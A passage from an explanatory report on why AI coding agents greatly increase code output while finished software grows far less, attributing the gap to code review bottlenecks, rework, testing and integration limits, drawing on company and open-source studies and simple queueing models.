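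These problems affect the estimated level of work more than the trend. The rise since late 2025 reflects more work per day, unless the models overestimate recent code changes more than older ones or the contributors have changed how they commit. But about three-quarters of the days in the latest quarter contained less than 12 hours of estimated work. Epoch regards its figures as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less software or built it differently.

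### How much of the gap could this explain?

In the GitHub data, interactive agents raised lines of code to 8.4 times their earlier level and releases to 1.2 times, so lines per release rose sevenfold. Dividing by 1.83 to adjust for wordiness reduces that to 3.8, or to between 2.7 and 5.7 across Kwa's range. METR's survey allows a rough adjustment for easy, low-value tasks, because the median gain in speed was 1.5 to 2.1 times the median gain in value. Dividing the 3.8 by that ratio leaves a factor of about 1.8 to 2.6.

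By this calculation, mismeasurement could explain most of the difference between lines and releases. The calculation combines data from ten developers using early-2025 tools with a 2026 survey of different people, so it is only a rough estimate. It may also exclude too much code, because low-value features can still go into releases.

For more typical developers, there is a smaller gap between lines and releases left to explain. In the middle of the GitHub sample, lines grew 2.4 times as much as releases, and adjusting for wordiness alone would reduce that to 1.3. METR's second trial began while many of the GitHub developers were starting to use agents, and the time savings it found were much closer to the 20% rise in releases than to the 741% rise in lines. Those savings are probably underestimates, and they don't include the extra work that people can do by running several agents at once.

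Commits roughly doubled while releases rose by a fifth. Wordiness is a much weaker explanation for this gap, because longer code doesn't have to mean more commits. Low-value work could account for some or all of the gap, but so could useful changes waiting for review, testing or release.

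## What happens to the extra code inside companies?

Researchers can trace a code change further in company records than in public GitHub data, because company records link the code to the ticket it was written for. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analyses such records from Jellyfish, whose software managers use to track their engineering teams. The August 2026 version of the working paper covers about 300 million work events from roughly 700,000 workers at 718 firms, between January 2021 and March 2026. The data combine staff records, code changes, tickets, calendars and the use of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

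The two Harvard economists measure finished work mainly by counting the tickets that teams resolve in Jira, a ticket tracker. A team resolves a ticket once its code is running in the live product, so the measure includes online services that never publish a numbered release. The economists also count epics, which are groups of tickets that make up a whole project or feature.

### Comparing early and late adopters

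Chen and Stratton estimate AI's effect by comparing firms that took it up at different times, a method economists call staggered difference-in-differences. Suppose one firm starts using agents in March 2025 and a similar firm waits until December. Over the summer, the first firm's code output rises by 40% and the second's by 10%. The second firm has no agents yet, so its 10% is an estimate of how much the first firm's output would have risen without them. The other 30 percentage points are the estimated effect of agents.

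The key assumption is that, without AI, the early adopters would have developed in the same way as the late adopters and the firms that never adopted. Chen and Stratton support this by pointing out that buying software usually involves legal approval, security checks and a small pilot. How long those steps take varies a lot between firms and plausibly has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. This argument is good for delays of a few months but weaker for longer ones, because a firm that needs an extra year to approve a tool may be slow in other ways too. A firm might also tighten its review rules when it brings in agents, and the estimated effect of AI would then include the effect of the new rules.

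Adoption here refers to the whole firm. In an earlier article on the Jellyfish data, Chen and Stratton dated it from when a firm began using a business licence for Copilot or Cursor. The estimates therefore average over everyone at the firm, including engineers who never open the tool. If half the engineers used agents and the firm's code output rose by 30%, the users would be writing about 60% more. The comparison firms are from the same period, so private use of AI there could hide part of the effect. The GitHub study avoided this problem.

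### How much more work do teams finish?

In the August version, AI assistants (autocomplete and chat) raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, all statistically significant.

Neither kind of tool led to a significant rise in resolved tickets or epics. The estimates were slightly above zero, and for agents Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise of more than 12%. So firms produced more code and pull requests without a matching increase in finished work.

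A newer version, dated November 14, has larger estimates. Woodruff (2026) summarised them in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, a piece in a software development newsletter.

| | August version | November version, according to Woodruff |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Workers | about 700,000 | 720,542 |
| Work events | about 300 million | 445 million |
| Data run to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
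| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved tickets | not significant, at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline significant |

*Produktivität mit KI* (2026), an episode of the podcast Software Architektur im Stream, gives the same numbers of firms and developers for the new version, but the estimated effects come only from Woodruff's account.

On these figures, the gap inside companies is far smaller than on GitHub. Lines of code per resolved ticket rose by about 27%, whereas lines per release in the GitHub study rose sevenfold. Much of the difference arises because the amount of code grew by 44% in the company study and 741% in the GitHub study. The least active developers' large percentage gains pull up the GitHub average, while the company figure includes people who don't use agents. Wordier code could easily account for the 27% rise in lines per ticket, but it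 doesn't explain why firms also needed about 19% more pull requests per ticket.

Even that smaller gap is uncertain. If "borderline" means that the ticket estimate is right at the usual threshold for significance, the true rise in tickets could be anywhere from about zero to 27%. The share of the gain in pull requests that reaches customers could then be anywhere from none to nearly all.

### Why did the estimates rise?

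The two versions' ticket estimates are compatible, because August's upper limit of 12% falls well within the range that fits the November estimate. The increase in the code estimates could have come from better tools, longer use or a different sample.

Better tools are a plausible cause. The GitHub study found that Claude Code's effect on commits rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025. The November version has about nine months of data from after that release, compared with about four in the August version.

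Longer use would have a similar effect. A firm that adopted agents in September 2025 had used them for about six months when the first dataset ended and eleven when the second did. In the extra months, more of its engineers would probably have started using agents, raising the firm's average even if the agents hadn't improved. Projects started with agents would also have had more time to reach customers.

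The sample also changed more than five months of new data can explain. The November version has about 145 million more events. If all of them came from the five added months, workers would have generated events at six times their earlier monthly rate, which isn't believable when pull requests rose by about a third. Chen and Stratton must have added older data or counted some of it differently. The number of firms also fell by 63 while the number of workers rose, so the firms that joined were probably larger than those that left.

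Rerunning the November analysis with the data cut off at March 2026 would show how much the sample affects the result. Until that is done, the change from 30% to 44% is not enough to establish a trend or to conclude that finished work has begun to catch up.

### What ticket counts can miss

A team could get more done while resolving the same number of tickets if each ticket became bigger. Chen and Stratton checked for this by training a machine-learning model to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each ticket. The average predicted time didn't change after firms adopted AI. Chen and Stratton also counted epics, whose number is harder to inflate by splitting work into smaller pieces, and found no significant rise in those either.

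This makes it unlikely that tickets became much larger, but it is weaker evidence about whether the work became better. A ticket for the invoice export button would look the same whether the engineer wrote a quick version or one with thorough tests that also handles invoices with no date. Jellyfish, in its summary of a preliminary version of the study, suggests that engineers may be spending the time they save on extra testing, careful reviews and cleaning up old code. It also suggests that firms are cautiously using AI for bug backlogs and maintenance instead of new features. Jellyfish sells AI-related analytics and has a commercial interest in the idea that AI's benefits are real but hard to see. Its guesses are still reasonable, and ticket counts can't rule them out.

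Some work never gets a ticket. An engineer who notices an ugly error message may now ask an agent to fix it on the spot, when previously it would have stayed on a list. Agents can also inflate the ticket count, because they make it easy to write twenty small tickets where a person would have written five. The predicted-time check should catch this splitting, since smaller tickets would have shorter predicted times.

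According to Jellyfish, the preliminary version of the study, which covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, found no visible shift towards higher-value work. If tickets are no bigger and no more valuable than before, the flat ticket count in the August version probably means that output did not grow. The main thing the count could miss is quality improvements that customers would notice only later.

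### Reviewers send more code back

The clearest change between coding and release was in review. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article on the August version, reports that average review time rose by 49% and comments per pull request by 35%. The share of pull requests on which reviewers asked for changes rose from about 13% to about 25% after firms adopted agents. Pull requests didn't become significantly larger, so size alone doesn't explain the longer reviews.

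The November figures are similar. According to Woodruff, pull requests took 56% longer to go from submission to approval and drew 39% more comments. The wait for a reviewer and the review itself each took nearly 60% longer.

AI reviewers may account for part of the rise in comments. Nearly 80% of the firms had used an AI review tool by March 2026, Pipeline Mag reports, and these tools wrote 23.3% of review comments. If the 35% rise includes those comments, and AI tools wrote almost none before firms adopted agents, people were writing only about 4% more comments per pull request. The rise in requests for changes is probably better evidence of extra work for engineers, who then have to revise their code and resubmit it for review.

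Firms responded to the extra code by moving people from coding to review. Woodruff reports that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. If the total for the two stayed the same, review went from about a third of it to about half. This shift helps explain how firms could write more code without finishing much more work.

Pull requests rose by 35.7% and each was under active review for 58.5% longer, which would have more than doubled the total time under review. Review labour rose by only 43.4%, so much of the "active" time was probably spent waiting for the author or reviewer to respond. Companies would also find it hard to move just anyone into review, since people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews.

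Open-source projects show how easily changes like these could be misread without a comparison group. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after they began working with agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient, but so did those of 228 developers in projects with no agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to a wider trend. Without the second group, it could have been mistaken for carelessness brought on by AI. The companies' reviews, by contrast, became longer and more demanding relative to those at firms that hadn't yet adopted agents.

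### Faros AI's figures

Faros AI, another company that sells engineering analytics, published a similar comparison in 2025, based on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Farrag cites its finding that teams with high AI use merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks. Their reviews took 91% longer, and their bug counts were 9% higher. Organisation-wide measures, such as how often new code was deployed, didn't improve.

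These are correlations, so they don't show what AI caused. Energetic teams may adopt AI sooner and also merge more work for other reasons. Like Chen and Stratton's figures, these show that pull requests increased more than finished tasks, but the sizes of the effects are much less reliable.

The two sources suggest different reasons why reviews take longer. In the Faros data, the average pull request was 154% larger, so reviewers were spending about a quarter less time per line than before, and the amount of code could explain the delay. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in size, which suggests the delay comes from something else about the code or from the rules for reviewing it. Earlier research by Jellyfish found that AI-assisted pull requests contained 18% more code, much closer to Chen and Stratton's result than to Faros AI's.

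### A model with quantity and quality

Chen and Stratton explain their results with a model in which AI changes both how much code engineers submit and how good it is. Either change can create a bottleneck in review, because more pull requests add to reviewers' work and lower-quality ones each need more review.

A simplified example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the invoicing company has nine engineers, who together work 45 days a week and switch between writing and reviewing pull requests as needed. Each pull request takes two days to write and one to review, so they finish 15 a week.

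| Situation | Days to write one | Days to review one | Finished per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Coding is twice as fast | 1 | 1 | 22.5 |
| Coding is twice as fast, and code needs more review | 1 | 1.5 | 18 |
| Coding is twice as fast, and review takes twice as long | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| Coding takes no time, and code needs more review | 0 | 1.5 | 30 |

Doubling the speed of coding raises output by 50% if the quality of the code doesn't change. If each pull request needs half a day more review, the gain shrinks to 20%. If each needs a full day more, the gain disappears. In the 20% case, the team now spends 27 of its 45 days on review, up from 15. Woodruff reports the same kind of shift from coding to review.

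The cause of the bottleneck affects what a firm can do about it. If there are too many pull requests, moving engineers into review helps a lot. If the code is worse, moving engineers still helps, but each one reviews less code, and the more lasting solution is better code. Relief in that case would "require improvements in the technology itself", according to the paper, as quoted by Pipeline Mag.

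The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that quality fell. Reviewers asked for changes on nearly twice the share of pull requests, although the pull requests were no larger. This could mean that the code was worse or that reviewers had become stricter. A junior engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated commits, after which the company began requiring a senior engineer to approve AI-written code. Only one person could give approval on that engineer's project, and they looked at the work about once a week. A rule like this would lengthen reviews even if most of the code were fine.

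Data on bugs don't settle the question. Woodruff says that in the November version, the number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly after firms adopted agents, and takes this as a sign that reviewers are catching the bad code before it ships. That could be right, but bug reports would also have stayed flat if the code was as good as before and reviewers were being overcautious. A typo also counts the same as an outage in these data.

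Open-source data give some independent evidence of lower quality. *Who Finishes the Job?* followed 6,774 merged pull requests from agents and 5,044 from people in the same projects. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' pull requests. Of the fixes to agents' work, 69.6% came from the same agent that wrote the original code, so many of these defects may have taken little human time to correct. If agents at companies also fix their own mistakes quickly, some defects may never be reported, and a flat count of bug reports could hide a decline in quality.

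### The forecast to 2031

Chen and Stratton also used their model to simulate the next five years. Woodruff reports that if review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031, or about 10% a year, and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, or about 35% a year.

The example of the nine engineers suggests why output would level off. As coding gets faster, engineers can move from coding to review, and output grows. Once coding takes almost no time, nearly everyone is already reviewing, so the nine engineers can finish no more than 30 pull requests a week, however much better their coding agents become.

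Neither figure is a prediction. Review will probably change over five years, since four-fifths of the firms have already tried AI review tools. These tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests in the August data, according to Pipeline Mag, so they could do much more. But 341% growth would mean shipping 4.4 times as much software. Companies would also have to decide what the software should do, test it and find people who want it, and any of these could become the next bottleneck.

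The simulation also depends on the effects measured so far, which changed considerably between August and November. The comparison between the two scenarios is more useful than either number alone. In the simulation, nearly three times as much software gets finished in 2031 with fast review as with slow review, even though coding improves in both scenarios.

### Are companies employing fewer engineers instead?

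A firm can benefit from AI by making the same amount of software with fewer people. Counts of its finished work would not show this gain.

In the August version, Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment after firms adopted agents. They measured a firm's total workforce by the number of people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn, and its engineering workforce by the number of active workers in Jellyfish. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but only a fall of more than 13.8% in engineering, so a large cut in engineers remains possible. A firm that cut its engineers by 13% and kept its output the same would get about 15% more output per remaining engineer, about the same as the rise in finished work reported in the November version.

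Layoff announcements aren't reliable evidence that this is happening. In February 2026, the payments company Block announced 4,000 job cuts, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, credited AI with making smaller teams possible. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter sceptical of claims about rapid disruption, argues that such stories are mostly "AI washing", in which companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

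Slower hiring is more plausible. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Anthropic interviewed its own customers, across many kinds of business, so the result may not be typical of software firms. A hiring slowdown would also take time to show up in Chen and Stratton's data. If 10% of a firm's engineers leave each year and it replaces half of them, its engineering staff shrinks by 5% in the first year, well within the range that the August estimates allow.

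Evidence from the wider economy fits this too. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) tracked Danish firms that first used AI in 2023. Compared with firms without AI, their employment had fallen 11% further below its earlier path by late 2025. The gap came from reduced hiring, especially in occupations where AI can do more of the work. Wages didn't change. These firms adopted AI before coding agents existed and mostly weren't software companies, so the 11% doesn't measure how agents affect engineering jobs.

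*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Over the next three, the executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. These changes are small compared with a 44% rise in lines of code, though most of these executives don't run software firms.

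Firm size may explain why the Danish study found an effect and Chen and Stratton didn't. In Denmark, the whole effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. The firms in Chen and Stratton's Jellyfish data average roughly 1,000 workers, counting everyone who appeared in the records over five years, so most of the people in the data probably work at companies with well over 100 staff.

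## Why does code review absorb so much of the gain?

In Chen and Stratton's August data, a 23% rise in pull requests came with much longer reviews. A modest rise in work can lengthen waits a lot when reviewers are already busy. But longer waits don't by themselves reduce what a team finishes, so they can't fully explain why so little of the extra code became finished work.

### How a small rise in pull requests can double the wait

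Suppose the invoicing company has one reviewer, who can handle ten pull requests a day, and developers submit seven a day on average. A queue still forms because the pull requests arrive at random. Five may come in one morning and none the next, and the reviewer can't use a quiet morning to get ahead on work that hasn't arrived.

The standard model of such a queue assumes that arrivals and review times are random. In this model, the average time from submission to the end of review is 1/(capacity − arrivals) days.

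| Submitted per day | Average time in review | Finished per day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.33 days | 7 |
| 8.61 (23% more) | 0.72 days | 8.61 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 9.5 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 9.9 |
| 12 | keeps growing | 10 |

When the team opens 23% more pull requests, they stay open more than twice as long on average, and the number open at any moment rises from about two to about six. The reviewer still gets through all of them, so the team ships 23% more than before, but each change reaches customers a few hours later.

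Output falls short only when the reviewer runs out of time, which happens here at ten submissions a day, or when reviews don't lead to finished changes. If the reviewer rejects all of the extra 1.61 pull requests, the team still finishes seven a day, but those seven take twice as long.

Rework can absorb as much of the gain. Reviewers at the firms Chen and Stratton studied eventually asked for changes on about a quarter of pull requests. If a quarter of all reviews lead to changes and another review, ten reviews a day finish only 7.5 pull requests. With 8.61 arriving each day, the queue keeps growing, and output rises by 7% instead of 23%.

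Real teams have several reviewers and can reassign people, so review waits rise less steeply. They still reach the same limit if agents add code faster than the team can add review capacity.

### Why teams can't simply add reviewers

Reviewing code well requires knowing the program it belongs to. A developer who has never worked on the invoicing program can check that the code for a new export button is tidy, but may not notice that it lets a clerk open a manager's files. Learning the program well enough to notice takes time, and the developers who already know it usually have the most reviews waiting.

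For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 others at a large software company in July and August 2026. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. Of the developers who had reviewed code before AI, 56% said keeping up had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review, far more than the 5% of the week in Microsoft's 2024 survey. However, the 2026 survey invited only people who had recently posted review comments.

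Larger changes are part of the problem. In the survey, 60% of developers said they ran into overly large pull requests more often than before AI, while 13% said less often. A reviewer has to work out how the parts of a change fit together, so one change to twenty files can be harder to check than twenty separate small changes.

Reviewers may also get less help from the author. Among the developers, 49% said authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change, while 26% said this happened less often. Normally a reviewer who doesn't understand something asks the author, who has already thought it through. If the author just passes the question to an agent, the reviewer has to do that thinking instead. Interviewees also said they could no longer skim the work of colleagues they trusted, because they didn't know how closely those colleagues had checked it themselves.

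Developers said that pull request descriptions included the necessary context more often than before, with no clear change in how often evidence of testing was missing. Only 9% of the people invited responded, and they made these comparisons from memory, so the survey is better evidence that reviewers feel overloaded than that the code got worse.

Firms also don't always encourage developers who could review code to do so. One interviewee mentioned needing to merge three pull requests a week, and others said performance reviews may give more weight to such counts than to other work. Reviewing a colleague's code adds to the colleague's count rather than the reviewer's.

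### The company that ordered its engineers to double their output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks the results using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers regard the company as close to a best case because it placed no limits on AI spending.

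The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, and the number merged per engineer rose at least as much. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

Some of the increase might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's share, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same that month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and was about 46% higher at the level of use reached by April 2026. The rest of the doubling came from a rise among all developers at the same time, in early 2026. Better models and AI review could have caused that rise, so the researchers estimate that AI multiplied output by between roughly 1.5 and 2.09.

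The true gain could be below the lower end of this range. Two methods designed for staggered adoption estimated average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual threshold. By 2026 few developers hadn't adopted AI, so those methods had a small comparison group. The heaviest AI users gained the most, but this may be because productive people use more AI.

#### Did developers just split their work or stay later?

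When managers count pull requests, developers can most easily raise the count by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. But He et al. found that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and that the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. Wordier AI code could hide some splitting, which weakens the evidence from line counts. However, the number of files per pull request didn't change, and splitting should have reduced it.

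Longer hours explain a small part of the gain. Developers went from 14.1 active days a month to 15.2, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The extra days account for at most a fifth of the increase. The timing also suggests that pressure wasn't the main cause, because output barely changed when the order came but rose when each developer started using AI.

Features and bug fixes made up a larger share of the extra pull requests than of earlier ones. But the researchers had no data on tickets or releases, so nobody knows how much more working software the company's customers got.

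#### What happened to review

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

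These figures imply that people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, while the number of reviewers grew by nearly as much. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comments.

Pull requests that received written comments took longer to merge after the surge. Before it, the slowest tenth of them took more than 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall merge times recovered only because more of the code was merged without written comments.

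The company merged twice as many pull requests per developer, but people examined a much smaller share of the merged code. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed. This is somewhat reassuring, but the measure misses many defects. The firms Chen and Stratton studied put much more labour into review and finished little extra work. The two results are consistent if a firm can choose between checking the extra code and shipping it quickly.

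### Do agents' pull requests get stuck in open source?

GitHub's June 2026 post, *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, reports that developers merged about 25 million pull requests on the site in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by 2026. Agents alone opened over 17 million in June, according to GitHub figures cited in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026).

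Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that projects merged agents' pull requests several times faster than people's. This doesn't mean the agents' work was better, because someone who assigns a task to an agent in their own project can merge the result straight away, while a stranger's contribution has to wait for a maintainer, one of the people who run the project. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%.

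*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) looked at code that configures servers and cloud services. Projects merged 78.9% of human pull requests, 76.3% of those that disclosed an agent's involvement and 87.4% of those where an agent was involved but not disclosed. Within the same project, however, pull requests with disclosed agent involvement were 10.4 percentage points less likely to be merged than human ones, and those with undisclosed involvement were 4 points less likely. Agents look better in the overall figures because people use them more in projects that accept most pull requests.

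Researchers disagree about whether human oversight is weakening. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same share as for human pull requests. But they warn that the result can reverse depending on whether the person who invoked the agent counts as a reviewer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers in open-source AI research projects were leaving fewer comments per line of code.

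Company data from the analytics vendor Faros AI look much worse. Faros compared each customer's periods of lowest and highest AI use, covering 22,000 developers in total. Treude and Baltes cite its findings that median time in review rose by 441.5% and merges without any review rose by 31.3%. Like the other Faros figures, these are only correlations.

### How maintainers have responded

The strain falls mainly on well-known projects that strangers want to contribute to. Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the database software Apache DataFusion, writes in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026) that some contributors submitted ten or more pull requests in a day, and that his review comments often drew what looked like unedited AI replies within minutes. He used to prioritize newcomers because the project needed more people to write code and he saw teaching them as an investment.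 Now that he can get code from an agent himself, he plans to prioritize people who use the software.

Maintainers flag few pull requests as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output, but the number is rising fast. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or renamed as slop and found 1,786, including 62 from January 2026 and 335 from July. Only 76 projects had any, and two of those accounted for 42% of the total. Most maintainers who close a bad pull request probably don't label it, so 1,786 is a minimum. Maintainers typically closed the flagged ones within three days, so these pull requests took up reviewers' time without adding to the software.

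GitHub has given projects more ways to keep such work out. In February 2026, it let them turn off pull requests or accept them only from approved collaborators (GitHub, 2026). In June, it added a limit on how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once. The limit makes outside contributors choose which of their changes are worth a reviewer's attention before submitting them.

Many projects have also written their own rules:

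- Rust, a programming language, accepts AI-written changes only if contributors disclose them and arrange them in advance.
- LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, bans agents that act without a person's approval.
- Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from people whom no maintainer has vouched for.
- The web browser Ladybird accepts code only from its maintainers.
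- OpenAI's Codex repository takes no outside code, on the grounds that Codex makes the writing fairly easy.

In November 2026, Open Source Says No, a website that tracks these policies, listed 22 projects that ban AI-written contributions outright, including the photo manager immich and the browser engine Servo.

Other projects use agents to handle their pull request queues. Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, had almost 800 open pull requests by late June. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that Vercel responded by deploying agents to work through the backlog. Some projects now refuse outside code and have their own agents write the fixes instead.

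Restrictions on outside contributions shorten the review queue but don't add reviewers. Chiang (2026) points out in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that they also do little about trust, because attackers have published malicious releases from accounts that projects already trusted. Projects that shut out strangers may also find it harder to recruit new maintainers.

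### Can AI do the reviewing?

Developers already use AI for review about as routinely as for coding. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 82% had used it to review code, and most of those used it at least half the time. 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made reviewing faster.

Yet developers who used AI for review reported slightly more trouble keeping up than the others, probably because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to try it. AI review may still help, since the same people might have struggled even more without it. But the finding suggests that the help hasn't been large enough to offset the extra code.

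AI reviewers find many real bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review code changes that had introduced bugs, which people later confirmed, without telling the agents anything was wrong. On 1,000 open-source changes, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time.

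The agent caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before merging and 64.2% of those found only afterwards. The second figure is arguably more impressive, because those bugs had already got past whatever review the change received. But the test measures only whether an agent finds known bugs and doesn't penalise false alarms, which take up reviewers' time. Performance was also up to 25.5% lower on a company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project.

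When AI reviews code, checking its comments can use up the time it saves. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier controlled study in which AI-generated reviews helped expert developers find more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. Company reports often give the share of AI comments that developers marked as resolved, which was 73.8% at the appliance maker Beko. But developers can close a comment without fixing the fault, as *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out.

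Human effort falls more clearly when people stop reviewing some changes altogether. At Meta, changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, the number of lines per change roughly doubled, and some large groups had thousands of changes awaiting review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's response, a system called RADAR. It scores how likely a change is to cause an outage, has a language model read the code, runs automated checks, and can then merge low-risk changes without waiting for a person. It had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged about 332,000 of them.

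Taking easy changes out of the queue can help a lot. If software cleared two of the 8.61 daily pull requests in the earlier example, the average time for the rest would fall from 0.72 days to 0.30, slightly less than before agents were in use. The actual benefit would be smaller, because the remaining changes would be the harder ones.

The changes RADAR approved caused far fewer incidents than other changes at Meta. RADAR picks the safest changes, so we would expect fewer incidents, and the result doesn't show that AI could safely approve the rest.

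### Should people stop reviewing code?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that firms should no longer require human review for most changes. He says agents can look for bugs, enforce style and explain changes to colleagues at lower cost and without a queue. He also argues that having people review everything agents write gives false assurance, because tired reviewers approve long, plausible-looking code without really reading it. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which a named person is legally responsible.

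The doubling-mandate study supports part of this argument. When reviewers' workload doubled, most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment. For many changes, the realistic alternative to an AI review is a person just clicking "approve", and the AI review is probably better.

The main objection is that human review provides an independent check. A model that reviews its own code, or code from a similar model, may miss a mistake because it makes the same one in review. For example, an agent may write an export button that fails on invoices without a date, then approve it because both the code and the review rely on the wrong assumption that every invoice has one. Monperrus acknowledges the risk and suggests using several different models and training them to express uncertainty.

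The bug-finding results don't settle this, because the changes in that test date from 2015 to 2026 and people wrote many of them before coding agents existed. An agent that is good at spotting human mistakes may be worse at spotting its own. A better test would have agents look for bugs that agents had introduced, and compare reviewers built on the same model as the code's author with reviewers built on a different one.

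Review also keeps people familiar with the code. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues held back from fully automating review because it was the main way to follow what was happening in the product. A team that fully automates review may ship faster for a while but later have fewer people who can tell whether a risky change is safe.

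## How much is absorbed by testing, integration and repair?

Even if review took no time, a team would still have to combine each approved change with everyone else's, test the result and release it without breaking anything for customers. Work can pile up at any of these steps, and when a defect gets through, someone has to go back to code they thought they had finished.

### From approval to customers

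When a developer merges the invoice export button, a server rebuilds the whole program and runs the tests again, because the main code may have changed since the developer started the branch. This practice is called continuous integration. If everything passes, the company usually deploys the new version in stages, for example to 1% of customers first, then to everyone after an hour of watching for errors. If invoices start failing, the company can roll customers back to the previous version while someone fixes the change or reverts it (takes it out of the code).

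Two changes can clash even if each works by itself. When two developers edit the same lines, version control software can't combine their edits, and one of them has to resolve the conflict by hand. Other clashes are harder to spot. One developer might rename an invoice's date field while another writes an export button that uses the old name. Each change passes its tests, but the program breaks once both are merged.

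Any two open changes can clash, so the number of possible clashes grows faster than the number of changes. Suppose each pair has a 2% chance of clashing:

| Changes open at once | Pairs | Expected clashes | Chance that a given change clashes with another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.2 | 8% |
| 10 | 45 | 0.9 | 17% |
| 20 | 190 | 3.8 | 32% |

Slow review makes this worse by keeping changes open longer. In Chen and Stratton's November data, the number of pull requests rose by 36% and approval took 56% longer, which implies about 2.1 times as many pull requests open at once and roughly 4.5 times as many pairs that could clash. Teams can lower the 2% by keeping changes small and dividing the program so that people rarely edit the same files.

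Testing capacity can run short too. If the invoicing team's tests take half an hour and it tests changes one at a time, it can test 16 in an eight-hour day. It could instead test changes in pairs and retest them separately only when a pair fails. If 10% of changes fail, pairing raises capacity to about 23 a day. If 30% fail, about half the pairs fail and the team gains nothing. Renting more servers lets the team test several changes at the same time, but then each test leaves out the other changes being tested.

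Agents can write both code and tests, but more tests don't always catch more mistakes. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites an experiment in which prompting agents to write more tests did not significantly change how often they solved a task. Many of their tests only displayed what the program was doing, without checking that it was right.

Some companies have had to expand their testing, integration and repair work. Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), and the company responded by changing its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity.

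### Is code getting stuck before the main branch?

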